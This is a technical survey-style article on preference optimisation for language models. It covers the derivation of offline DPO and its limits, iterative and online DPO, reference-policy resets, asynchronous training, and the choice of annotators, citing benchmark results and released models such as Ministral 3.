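# Iterative DPO, online DPO, REBEL and Nash-based preference optimisation for language models

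## Offline DPO and what a fixed dataset cannot provide

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to train a model on such judgements. Developers apply DPO after training the model on a large body of text and then on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, which produces the "SFT model").

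Offline DPO, the original form, uses comparisons that all exist before training starts, and the model generates nothing while it trains. Iterative DPO works in a few large rounds and draws new responses from the latest model before each one, while online DPO draws them for every update. REBEL fits the size of the difference in score between two responses. Nash-based methods drop the assumption that every response has a score. All of these methods reuse some of the mathematics of offline DPO.

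### Preference pairs and the objective

In this literature, a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The chosen and rejected labels come from an annotator, which can be a person, a reward model (which scores individual responses), another language model or a program that checks answers.

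To turn such labels into something trainable, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The assumption is restrictive because no set of scores can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

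RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs under this assumption and then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. RLHF usually optimises this objective with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples from the policy throughout training and raises the probability of responses that score well.

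### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO reaches the same objective without the reward model and without the sampling. The derivation takes four steps.

**The best policy has a closed form.** The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the policy. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ therefore turns it into a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

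Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. In words, the best policy is the reference policy with high-scoring responses weighted up. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores 0.1 more than another gains a factor of $e\approx 2.7$ over it.

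**The reward is a function of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every response the model could write. Sampling is impractical because rare responses with very high scores dominate the sum. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

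**Subtraction removes the constant.** $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same for both members of a pair:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\,\Big[\big(\log\pi^*(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)-\big(\log\pi^*(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is why DPO needs pairs. The cancellation loses no relevant information, because adding the same constant to every response's score for a given prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy.

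**The trainable policy takes the place of the best one.** Putting the policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and asking it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

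The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio margin, which is the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference policy, minus the corresponding change for the rejected response.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and training has moved the log-ratios for one pair to $+2$ for the chosen response and $-3$ for the rejected one. The policy is now about 7 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen response, and about 20 times less likely to write the rejected one. The margin is $2-(-3)=5$, which scaling by $\beta$ reduces to 0.5. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response is therefore $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62=0.47$. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. To predict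 the label with 90% confidence, the policy would need a margin of 22.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{margin})$. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute less. For the example pair, $\sigma(-0.5)$ is 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start of training.

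### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of $-10$ and $-15$ give the same 0.47 as $+2$ and $-3$, although in the first case the policy has become less likely to write either response, and the lost probability has gone to text that appears nowhere in the dataset. A good margin also does not mean that the policy assigns the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked their DPO-trained models on the training pairs and found that the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of them. DPO trains the policy to classify pairs, in the hope that it will also become a good generator. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that offline training produces good classifiers but weaker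 generators than online training.

The DPO derivation holds for preference pairs from any source, so the source would not matter if the data were unlimited and covered every response. When the dataset is finite, the choice of responses matters a great deal. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes having a language model label fresh responses during training, distinguishes two mismatches.

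The *initial distribution shift* exists when another model wrote the responses in the dataset. Guo and colleagues demonstrated it with GPT-2 Large, a small older model, which assigned clearly lower probabilities to text from the larger PaLM 2-S than to its own summaries. The *gradual distribution shift* arises during training. Even if the starting model wrote every response in the dataset, each update moves the policy away from that model, so the pairs no longer match what the policy would write. Responses drawn from the current policy are called on-policy and all others off-policy, so offline DPO is off-policy from the second update onwards, whatever the source of its data.

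*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, makes the strongest claim about why a policy learns poorly from pairs it would never write: DPO cannot learn responses outside the range of the reference policy, because the implied reward of such a response diverges and the gradient vanishes. Taken literally, this goes too far. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every log-ratio is initially zero and every pair has the same initial weight of one half, however improbable its text.

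A weaker version holds. Suppose a chosen response has a log-probability of $-300$, while the policy's own responses of that length have log-probabilities around $-100$. Training raises the chosen response to $-250$ and leaves the rejected response's log-probability unchanged. The margin is now 50, the scaled margin is 5 and the loss is below 0.01, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even though the policy is still very unlikely to write anything like the chosen response.

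*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), however, reports experiments in which pairs from the current policy did not always help more than pairs from elsewhere. It argues that distribution shift may not be the main factor once it is separated from the diversity and quality of the responses. For example, a stronger model's answers are off-policy, but they may also be better than the current policy's.

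### Two baselines with one name

The initial shift is easy to remove by sampling responses from the starting model, having them labelled, and training on them as a fixed dataset, but the gradual shift remains. The literature uses "offline DPO" both for this setup and for training on responses from other models, so the meaning of a reported gain over offline DPO depends on which baseline was used.

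One baseline trains on pairs written by other models. For offline DPO, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS on human preference datasets that others had already collected. Meng and colleagues' "Base" setup also uses existing pairs, from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback.

The alternative is *pairs sampled once from the starting model*. In their "Instruct" setup, Meng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts, drew five new responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, and had a small ranking model pick the best and the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) do much the same in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They define $s$ as the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses, so offline DPO is the case $s=\infty$. More recently, *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent on about 21,000 pairs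 of this kind to avoid the cost of online training.

The original DPO paper falls between the two. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference policy, but they also wanted to reuse public data, and the preference pairs in their summarisation experiment came from a different, similarly trained SFT model. Where no SFT model was available, they first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, which moves the reference policy closer to the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a mixed approach that generates one batch from the model before training and adds it to older off-policy pairs.

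How much does the choice matter? In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 8.4% to 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in the Base setup, and from 17.1% to 26.8% in the Instruct setup. It is tempting to credit the self-sampled pairs with the larger gain, but the two setups also differ in their starting model and in who labelled the pairs. Matrenok and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because they tried both kinds of data on the same models. With UltraFeedback prompts, most of the best runs of the older algorithms, DPO among them, used responses sampled from the model before training. Their explanation is the low quality of the responses in UltraFeedback, which is not a distribution-shift explanation at all. (Their labels are a trap for the reader: they call the dataset's pairs "offline" and the self-sampled ones "off-policy".)

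So when an online method beats offline DPO trained on other models' pairs, the lead may come from either shift, better responses or a better annotator. A harder and more informative test is to compare it with offline DPO trained on pairs sampled once from the starting model and labelled by the same annotator, because the remaining difference is then mostly the gradual shift.

### How the scores are computed

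Most results in this field are win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to an opponent's. The opponent and the judge vary.

| Measure | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user queries | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Summarisation in Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit posts | human-written summaries | GPT-4 |
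| Summarisation in Guo and colleagues | Reddit posts | the SFT model | Gemini Pro |

On AlpacaEval 2.0 the judge gives a probability that the trained model's response is better, and the raw win rate is the average over all 805 instructions. Judges like long answers, so the raw figure is easy to inflate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard responses ran from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked for detail. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

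$$p(\text{win})=\sigma\left(\text{model}+\phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\text{difference in length}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right)+\text{instruction difficulty}\right)$$

The length-controlled (LC) win rate is the average of the predictions with the length term set to zero. It estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. With this correction, the same change of instructions moves GPT-4 Turbo's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The Mistral figures above are LC win rates.

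Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena and filters them for difficulty. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates the two responses on a five-point scale, in both orders to cancel any preference for position (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). A Bradley-Terry fit converts the 1,000 verdicts per model into a win rate. The standard score does not correct for length. Telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With an optional adjustment for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8.

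The summarisation scores come from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. These win rates are not directly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, who compare against the untuned SFT model. Guo and colleagues also asked human raters to score responses from 1 to 5 and pick the best. Both automatic judges and human raters are noisy on this task. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% of the comparisons involving DPO summaries, and the raters agreed with each other on 65%.

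Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Lanchantin and colleagues scored one offline DPO model on AlpacaEval with two judges, and its LC win rate was 53.2% with GPT-4 Turbo and 38.3% with GPT-4o. AlpacaEval also doesn't fix the decoding settings, which determine how a model picks each next word. Matrenok and colleagues point out that, for the same Llama 3 8B model, one group always took the most probable word, with a penalty on repetition, while another tried several levels of randomness and reported the one it chose. A gap of a few points between two methods therefore means little unless the same team measured both.

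## When to draw new responses and when to reset the reference policy

To reduce the gradual distribution shift, developers have to go back to the model for new responses while training is still under way. Iterative DPO, online DPO and most REBEL and Nash-based methods do this with the same loop:

1. Draw two or more responses to each prompt in a batch from a recent copy of the policy.
2. Get an annotator to score or compare the responses.
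3. Form preference pairs from the labelled responses.
4. Update the policy on those pairs, with the DPO loss or another pairwise loss.
5. Copy the new weights to the generating model and go back to step 1 with the next prompts.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual iterative version. A preference model trained on existing pairs judges several responses per prompt, and the most and least preferred become a new training pair. Each of the $T$ rounds uses a different $1/T$ of the prompts. Guo and colleagues use the fastest version of this loop, in which they draw two responses, use a language model to choose the better one, and update the policy immediately.

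The loop has one mathematical oddity. The policy's parameters $\theta$ now affect the loss in two ways, because they determine which responses turn up in the pair as well as the probabilities inside the loss. Writing $\ell_\theta$ for the loss on one pair, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big]$$

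Guo and colleagues keep only the first term. No gradient passes through the sampling or the labelling, so each update treats its pair exactly as offline DPO would treat a pair from a fixed dataset. Dropping the second term probably loses little of value, because it would make high-loss pairs less likely however good their responses are, and the policy could lower its loss by generating only pairs that are easy to rank.

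### One scale from offline to online

The methods differ most in how often they carry out step 5. Lanchantin and colleagues' interval $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model, lets us compare them all. An iterative round corresponds to a large $s$. For example, *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) makes one pass over 12,000 pairs in batches of 8 before generating again, so $s=1{,}500$.

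| Regime | $s$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | ∞ | one fixed set of pairs |
| Iterative DPO | one round, often hundreds or thousands of updates | Fu and Xue: 1,500 |
| Semi-online DPO | a few updates to about a hundred | Lanchantin and colleagues: 5, 10 and 100 |
| Online DPO | 1 | Guo and colleagues |

The borders between the middle rows are set by convention. If all the responses for an interval of $s$ updates are generated at its start, the first update uses fresh responses and the last uses responses that are $s-1$ updates old, so the average age is $(s-1)/2$.

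The number of updates since the responses were drawn is a crude measure of staleness, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further per update. The number of prompts may also matter. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chat with 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so $s=100$ would have frozen the generating model for about three passes over the data, and they found that setting too unstable. On mathematics, with a far larger pool of problems, $s=100$ did about as well as fully online training. The two tasks also differed in $\beta$, optimiser settings and the treatment of the reference policy, so the number of prompts is only one possible explanation.

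### A reset reference changes the target

Developers can decide how often to reset the reference policy separately from how often to draw new responses. Guo and colleagues refresh the generating model at every update but still measure all log-ratios against the original SFT model. Alternatively, each round can start with the latest checkpoint as both the trainable policy and the reference. Fu and Xue treat this as the standard form of iterative DPO.

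The choice looks like bookkeeping, but it changes what the training aims at. Call the starting policy $\pi_0$. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimum, the one from the DPO derivation:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Fresh responses can help the policy get there, but exact training would arrive in the first round and then stay put. With a reset reference, the result of the first round, $\pi_1$, takes the place of $\pi_0$ in the second:

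$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

Each further round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$ has exactly this optimum. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for a related method that trains on weighted samples. They identify the repeated step as policy mirror descent, an optimisation scheme that penalises distance from the previous policy at every step.

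If a prompt has two responses that are initially equally likely, with $\beta=1$ and a reward gap of 0.5, one round multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ and raises its probability to 62%. Three rounds with resets multiply the odds by $e^{1.5}\approx4.48$, which gives 82%, and ten rounds would give over 99%. With a fixed reference, the probability stays at 62% no matter how many rounds follow. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.03 after one round and 0.22 after three with resets. No term in the loss measures this total divergence, because each round's penalty covers only the distance from the last checkpoint.

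The derivation assumes exact optimisation and an unchanged reward. Exact optimisation requires pairs that cover every response that matters and training to convergence. Real rounds often consist of one pass at a low learning rate, so the policy may move less than the formula predicts. Shu and colleagues model such inexact rounds as drift away from the exact step. If the reward changes between rounds, for instance because a developer retrains the reward model, the exponent becomes $\sum_t r_t/\beta$. Errors that are independent between rounds then partly cancel, while an error shared by every round grows in proportion to $T$.

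When iterative DPO with resets beats offline DPO at the same $\beta$, some of the improvement may come from the weaker pull towards the starting model rather than from fresh data. A fair comparison would also include offline DPO with a smaller $\beta$.

A reset at every single update is a curious limiting case. The policy and the reference are then identical whenever the gradient is computed, the log-ratio margin is always zero, and the gradient of the loss reduces to

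$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

When the reference is refreshed along with the generating model, $\beta$ only scales the step, and nothing in the loss holds the policy near any earlier model. Lanchantin and colleagues report doing this in their online runs on mathematics. For chat they kept the reference fixed and used $\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.1.

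### Evidence for resetting, and compromises

*sDPO* (2024) shows the effect of resetting the reference by itself, because it never samples new responses. It splits a fixed preference dataset into chunks and trains on them in turn, using the model from each chunk as the reference for the next. This did better than ordinary DPO on all the data at once. The paper's explanation is that the later reference already separates the chosen and rejected responses better. On the preference data, the gap between their log-probabilities (chosen minus rejected) averaged −38.6 for the SFT model and −25.1 for the model trained on the first chunk. The log-ratio margin is the policy's gap minus the reference's gap, so after the reset the policy's gap has to be about 13.5 larger to reach the same loss.

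*sDPO* also warns against using a reference that has already trained on the same pairs, because its gap on them can be extremely high. Zhang and colleagues' recipe avoids this problem by using separate prompts for each round.

A stronger reference does not always help. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tried stronger models as references. A model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B did best with Mistral-v0.2 as its reference, but the same reference did not improve Tulu-2-7B, which gained from Llama 3 instead. The best $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.02 when the SFT model was its own reference, and larger with a stronger, suitable one. This fits the arithmetic of compounding, since a reference already closer to the target requires a smaller change to reach it.

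Results from multi-round training are mixed on whether resetting the reference helps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a comparison in which a variant called M-DPO performed better with an updated reference than with a fixed one. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that response length was more likely to collapse with a fixed reference. But when Fu and Xue ran three rounds of iterative DPO with resets on Llama-3.2-3B, quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

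*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether traits amplify over repeated finetuning cycles. Each cycle used at most 160 pairs, with chosen responses from the previous cycle's model and rejected responses from the initial model. Misanthropy, one of the traits tested, did not amplify when every cycle restarted from the initial model and also used it as the reference. This would be expected from the derivation, since only the data carries over between cycles.

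There are several compromises between a fixed and a fully reset reference. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes TR-DPO, which either replaces the reference at intervals or moves its parameters part of the way towards the current policy's. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a regression loss rather than DPO, and its target mixes the starting policy with the current one:

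$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the reward measured against a baseline. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the fixed reference and $\alpha=0$ the full reset. For values in between, compounding slows down and stops. If the reward never changes and every round is exact, the policy converges to the optimum that a fixed reference would give with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$. In the two-response example with $\alpha=0.5$, the better response has a probability of 62%, 68% and 71% after one, two and three rounds, and the probability levels off at 73%.

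Fu and Xue build the reference by averaging the weights of all checkpoints so far, with coefficients learned from preference data. A regularisation term keeps the coefficients spread out; without it, they tended to collapse onto a single checkpoint. GPT-4.1-nano preferred the final model's answers to the SFT model's 68.4% of the time with the term and 63.0% without it. Fu and Xue had deliberately flipped 10% of the preference labels, and they attribute the late decline of ordinary iterative DPO to label noise that builds up through the reference. Compounding drift from the starting model would explain the decline equally well, because an average that includes early checkpoints also lies closer to that model. Running ordinary iterative DPO with a larger $\beta$ would help to distinguish the two explanations.

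### Generating and training at the same time

Setting $s=1$ minimises staleness but slows training, because in a strictly online loop training and generation must wait for each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that one unusually long answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it is finished. With a larger $s$, the generating model does not change during the interval, so any number of machines can answer that interval's prompts in parallel.

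Software is also a reason, because libraries built for training are slow at generation. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a popular training library took 12 times as long as the inference library vLLM to generate responses with a 7-billion-parameter model. They therefore give generation and training separate processors and run both at once. The policy trains on one batch while the next is being generated, so it always learns from responses that are one update old.

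They tried this with online DPO on three tasks. For summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the asynchronous version matched the quality of the synchronous one and was 25% faster. That comparison flatters asynchrony a little, because only the asynchronous version used vLLM. For a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, both versions used it. Each won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, up from 31.8% for the SFT model, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% with asynchronous training and 52.2% with synchronous training, in 129 minutes instead of 218. (The paper calls this "68% faster", which is a gain in speed. As a saving in time it is 41%, close to the chatbot figure.)

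When generation and training take different amounts of time, one set of processors still sits idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested two ways to use this spare capacity. If generation is the bottleneck, the policy can take two or three updates on each batch, which raised the win rate per generated sample at the two smaller model sizes. If training is the bottleneck, the generating processors can write four responses per prompt instead of two. Training on the best and worst of the four reached the same win rate in half the steps. Both methods moved the policy further from the SFT model.

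### How stale the responses can be

A delay of one update therefore does almost no harm. To find out how much more delay online DPO can tolerate, Noukhovitch and colleagues generated $N$ batches at a time and trained on them one after the other, so $N$ equals $s$. They used small Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation task, with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, so the compounding effect cannot distort the comparison.

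PPO was the best method at $N=1$ and nearly as good at $N=2$, but its win rate fell steadily as the data aged. RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, also deteriorated. Online DPO held up best and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$. A run had 256 updates, so at $N=64$ the model generated responses only four times, which made online DPO the same as iterative DPO with four rounds.

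Increasing $N$ did less harm to larger policies. With 410 million parameters, the runs at $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended well short of the best combination of win rate and KL divergence, whereas with 2.8 billion parameters even the run at $N=64$ came close to it. Using a larger reward model did not have this effect.

DPO probably tolerates stale data partly because its loss doesn't contain the ratio between the current policy's probability for a response and the generating policy's. PPO and its relatives typically use this ratio as an importance weight to correct for stale data. The ratios multiply over tokens, so if every token of a 500-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times more likely. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that under heavy asynchrony, a few responses with enormous weights dominate the updates of REINFORCE, the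 basic policy-gradient algorithm, and of GRPO, a version of PPO that judges each response against others to the same prompt. Without these weights, DPO cannot fail in this particular way.

This can't be the full explanation, because Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses. That method needs no importance weights either, and it still lost much of its performance on stale data. They suggest that the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response is what makes DPO robust.

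Their sweep covers short summaries and models that are small by current standards. Lanchantin and colleagues extend the finding to an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics at $s=100$, but their chat runs show that the same interval can fail on other tasks. A delay of one update looks safe, and five or ten did little harm in their experiments. Whether longer delays are safe depends on the task and the model.

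Most work since then has tested other losses. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses an objective designed for off-policy data and reports better performance and speed than online DPO, with speedups of four times or more. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) repeated the sweep up to $N=128$ with a method that also uses no weights relative to the generating policy. Its accuracy with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%. Huang and colleagues kept the weights but lowered the learning rate whenever a few responses were at risk of dominating, and training remained stable with data 128 updates old. Tolerance of stale data is therefore no longer much of a reason to prefer DPO.

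When responses are long, the policy can change several times before the generating model finishes one answer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay that builds up during generation from the delay that builds up while a finished response waits to be used in training. Allowing older responses into training slowed early progress in its experiments, which again did not use DPO. In DPO, a finished response may also have to wait for the other response in its pair, because the pair can't be labelled until both are complete.

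### Use in released models

Noukhovitch and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, as their example of the iterative end of the scale, where developers generate and label data in large batches. They also report that the Allen Institute for AI used their one-step asynchronous scheme for its Tülu 3 models. This is evidence for the scheduling but not much evidence for the DPO loss, since the scheme also works with other losses.

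*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent and more detailed case. It describes Mistral's open-weight models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size has a Base version, which is only pretrained, and Instruct and Reasoning versions, which were both trained with online DPO. For the Instruct models, online DPO directly follows supervised fine-tuning. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss weights both possible orderings by these probabilities instead of treating one response as the winner. The developers also let the model run tools during generation, which improved its tool use.

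They report that online DPO improved agreement with human preferences significantly over both the SFT models and an offline variant. Fresh responses were particularly useful against artefacts that the model itself produces, such as answers that never end. An offline dataset written by other models may contain no such answers, in which case the policy would never learn to avoid them. In online training, these answers enter the data as soon as the model produces them, and a simple rule marks any response with an infinite loop as the rejected one.

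The Reasoning models had a longer training process, with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning first, then GRPO on mathematics, code and other tasks, and online DPO last. Liu and colleagues added the final stage because models trained to reason often lag in ordinary conversation. They removed the reasoning from each response before the reward model scored it, so the labels depended only on the answer. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, and the company released the version trained with online DPO.

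## Who or what labels the new responses

The DPO loss can use labels from anything that can pick the better of two responses, and the policy learns the annotator's preferences, including its mistakes. Mistral's developers, for example, combined a pairwise reward model for quality with a simple rule for endless answers.

| Annotator | How it labels | Main cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
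| People | read both responses and choose | pay and waiting time for every batch | disagreement, and a liking for flattery |
| Reward model | scores each response | a preference dataset and a training run | scores lose accuracy as the policy moves away from that dataset |
| Separate language model | follows a written prompt | running a large model on every pair | sensitivity to order and wording, and tastes of its own |
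| The policy itself | scores its own responses | extra generation | ties, and blind spots shared with the responses |
| Answer checker | compares the final answer with a known one | problems with known answers | ignores how the response got there |

### People

Most of the other annotators try to imitate human judgement. People struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two responses, so this field works with pairs. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for iterative DPO, cites Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as projects that collected further human ratings on responses from intermediate models. Both projects trained with PPO and had budgets that open-source developers lack.

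Online DPO makes human labelling even more expensive. Guo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changes visibly after about 2,000 updates, which requires 256,000 labels at 128 pairs per update. At a minute per pair, that is over 4,000 hours of work, and training would have to pause while people labelled each batch. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI feedback costs a tenth as much as human feedback.

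Human labels are also noisy, as the raters' disagreements over summaries showed, and some of their errors are systematic. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users trust sycophantic models more and rate them as better than models that don't affirm whatever the user has done. Collecting more human labels would average out the noise but not this bias.

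### A trained reward model

A reward model trained on a limited set of human labels can cheaply label any number of new responses. The name iterative DPO comes from a pipeline of this kind that Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) built on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaFarm in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. This model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, a fixed reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each instruction formed a pair. The second round started again from the SFT model and trained it on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. The second round also used more prompts, so the new responses may not account for all of the gain.

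*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Xiong and colleagues, provides a theory for such loops. Two policies answer each prompt. The main policy is the best one according to all the labels so far. The other, which Dong and colleagues call the enhancer, explores by staying fairly close to the main policy but favouring responses whose rewards are most uncertain given the existing labels. The new labels are added to the old ones, and both policies are then updated. With large enough batches, the number of rounds needed to get close to the optimum grows roughly in proportion to the complexity of the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, this takes about $d$ rounds. The enhancer needs a measure of uncertainty, which has a formula only in this linear case.

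Dong and colleagues therefore replace the enhancer with something simpler. In each of three rounds, their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy answers 20,000 prompts several times, with more randomness for half of the answers. A reward model trained on a broad mixture of public preference datasets ranks the answers, and the best and worst form a pair. DPO then trains on all the pairs collected so far, with the SFT model as a fixed reference and $\beta=0.1$. The LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 10.2% for the SFT model, 22.5% for offline DPO and 31.3% for the iterative version. Scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests stayed close to the SFT model's or improved. Another version reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval, but its academic scores fell significantly. Dong and colleagues chose which model to present by reading answers to test prompts.

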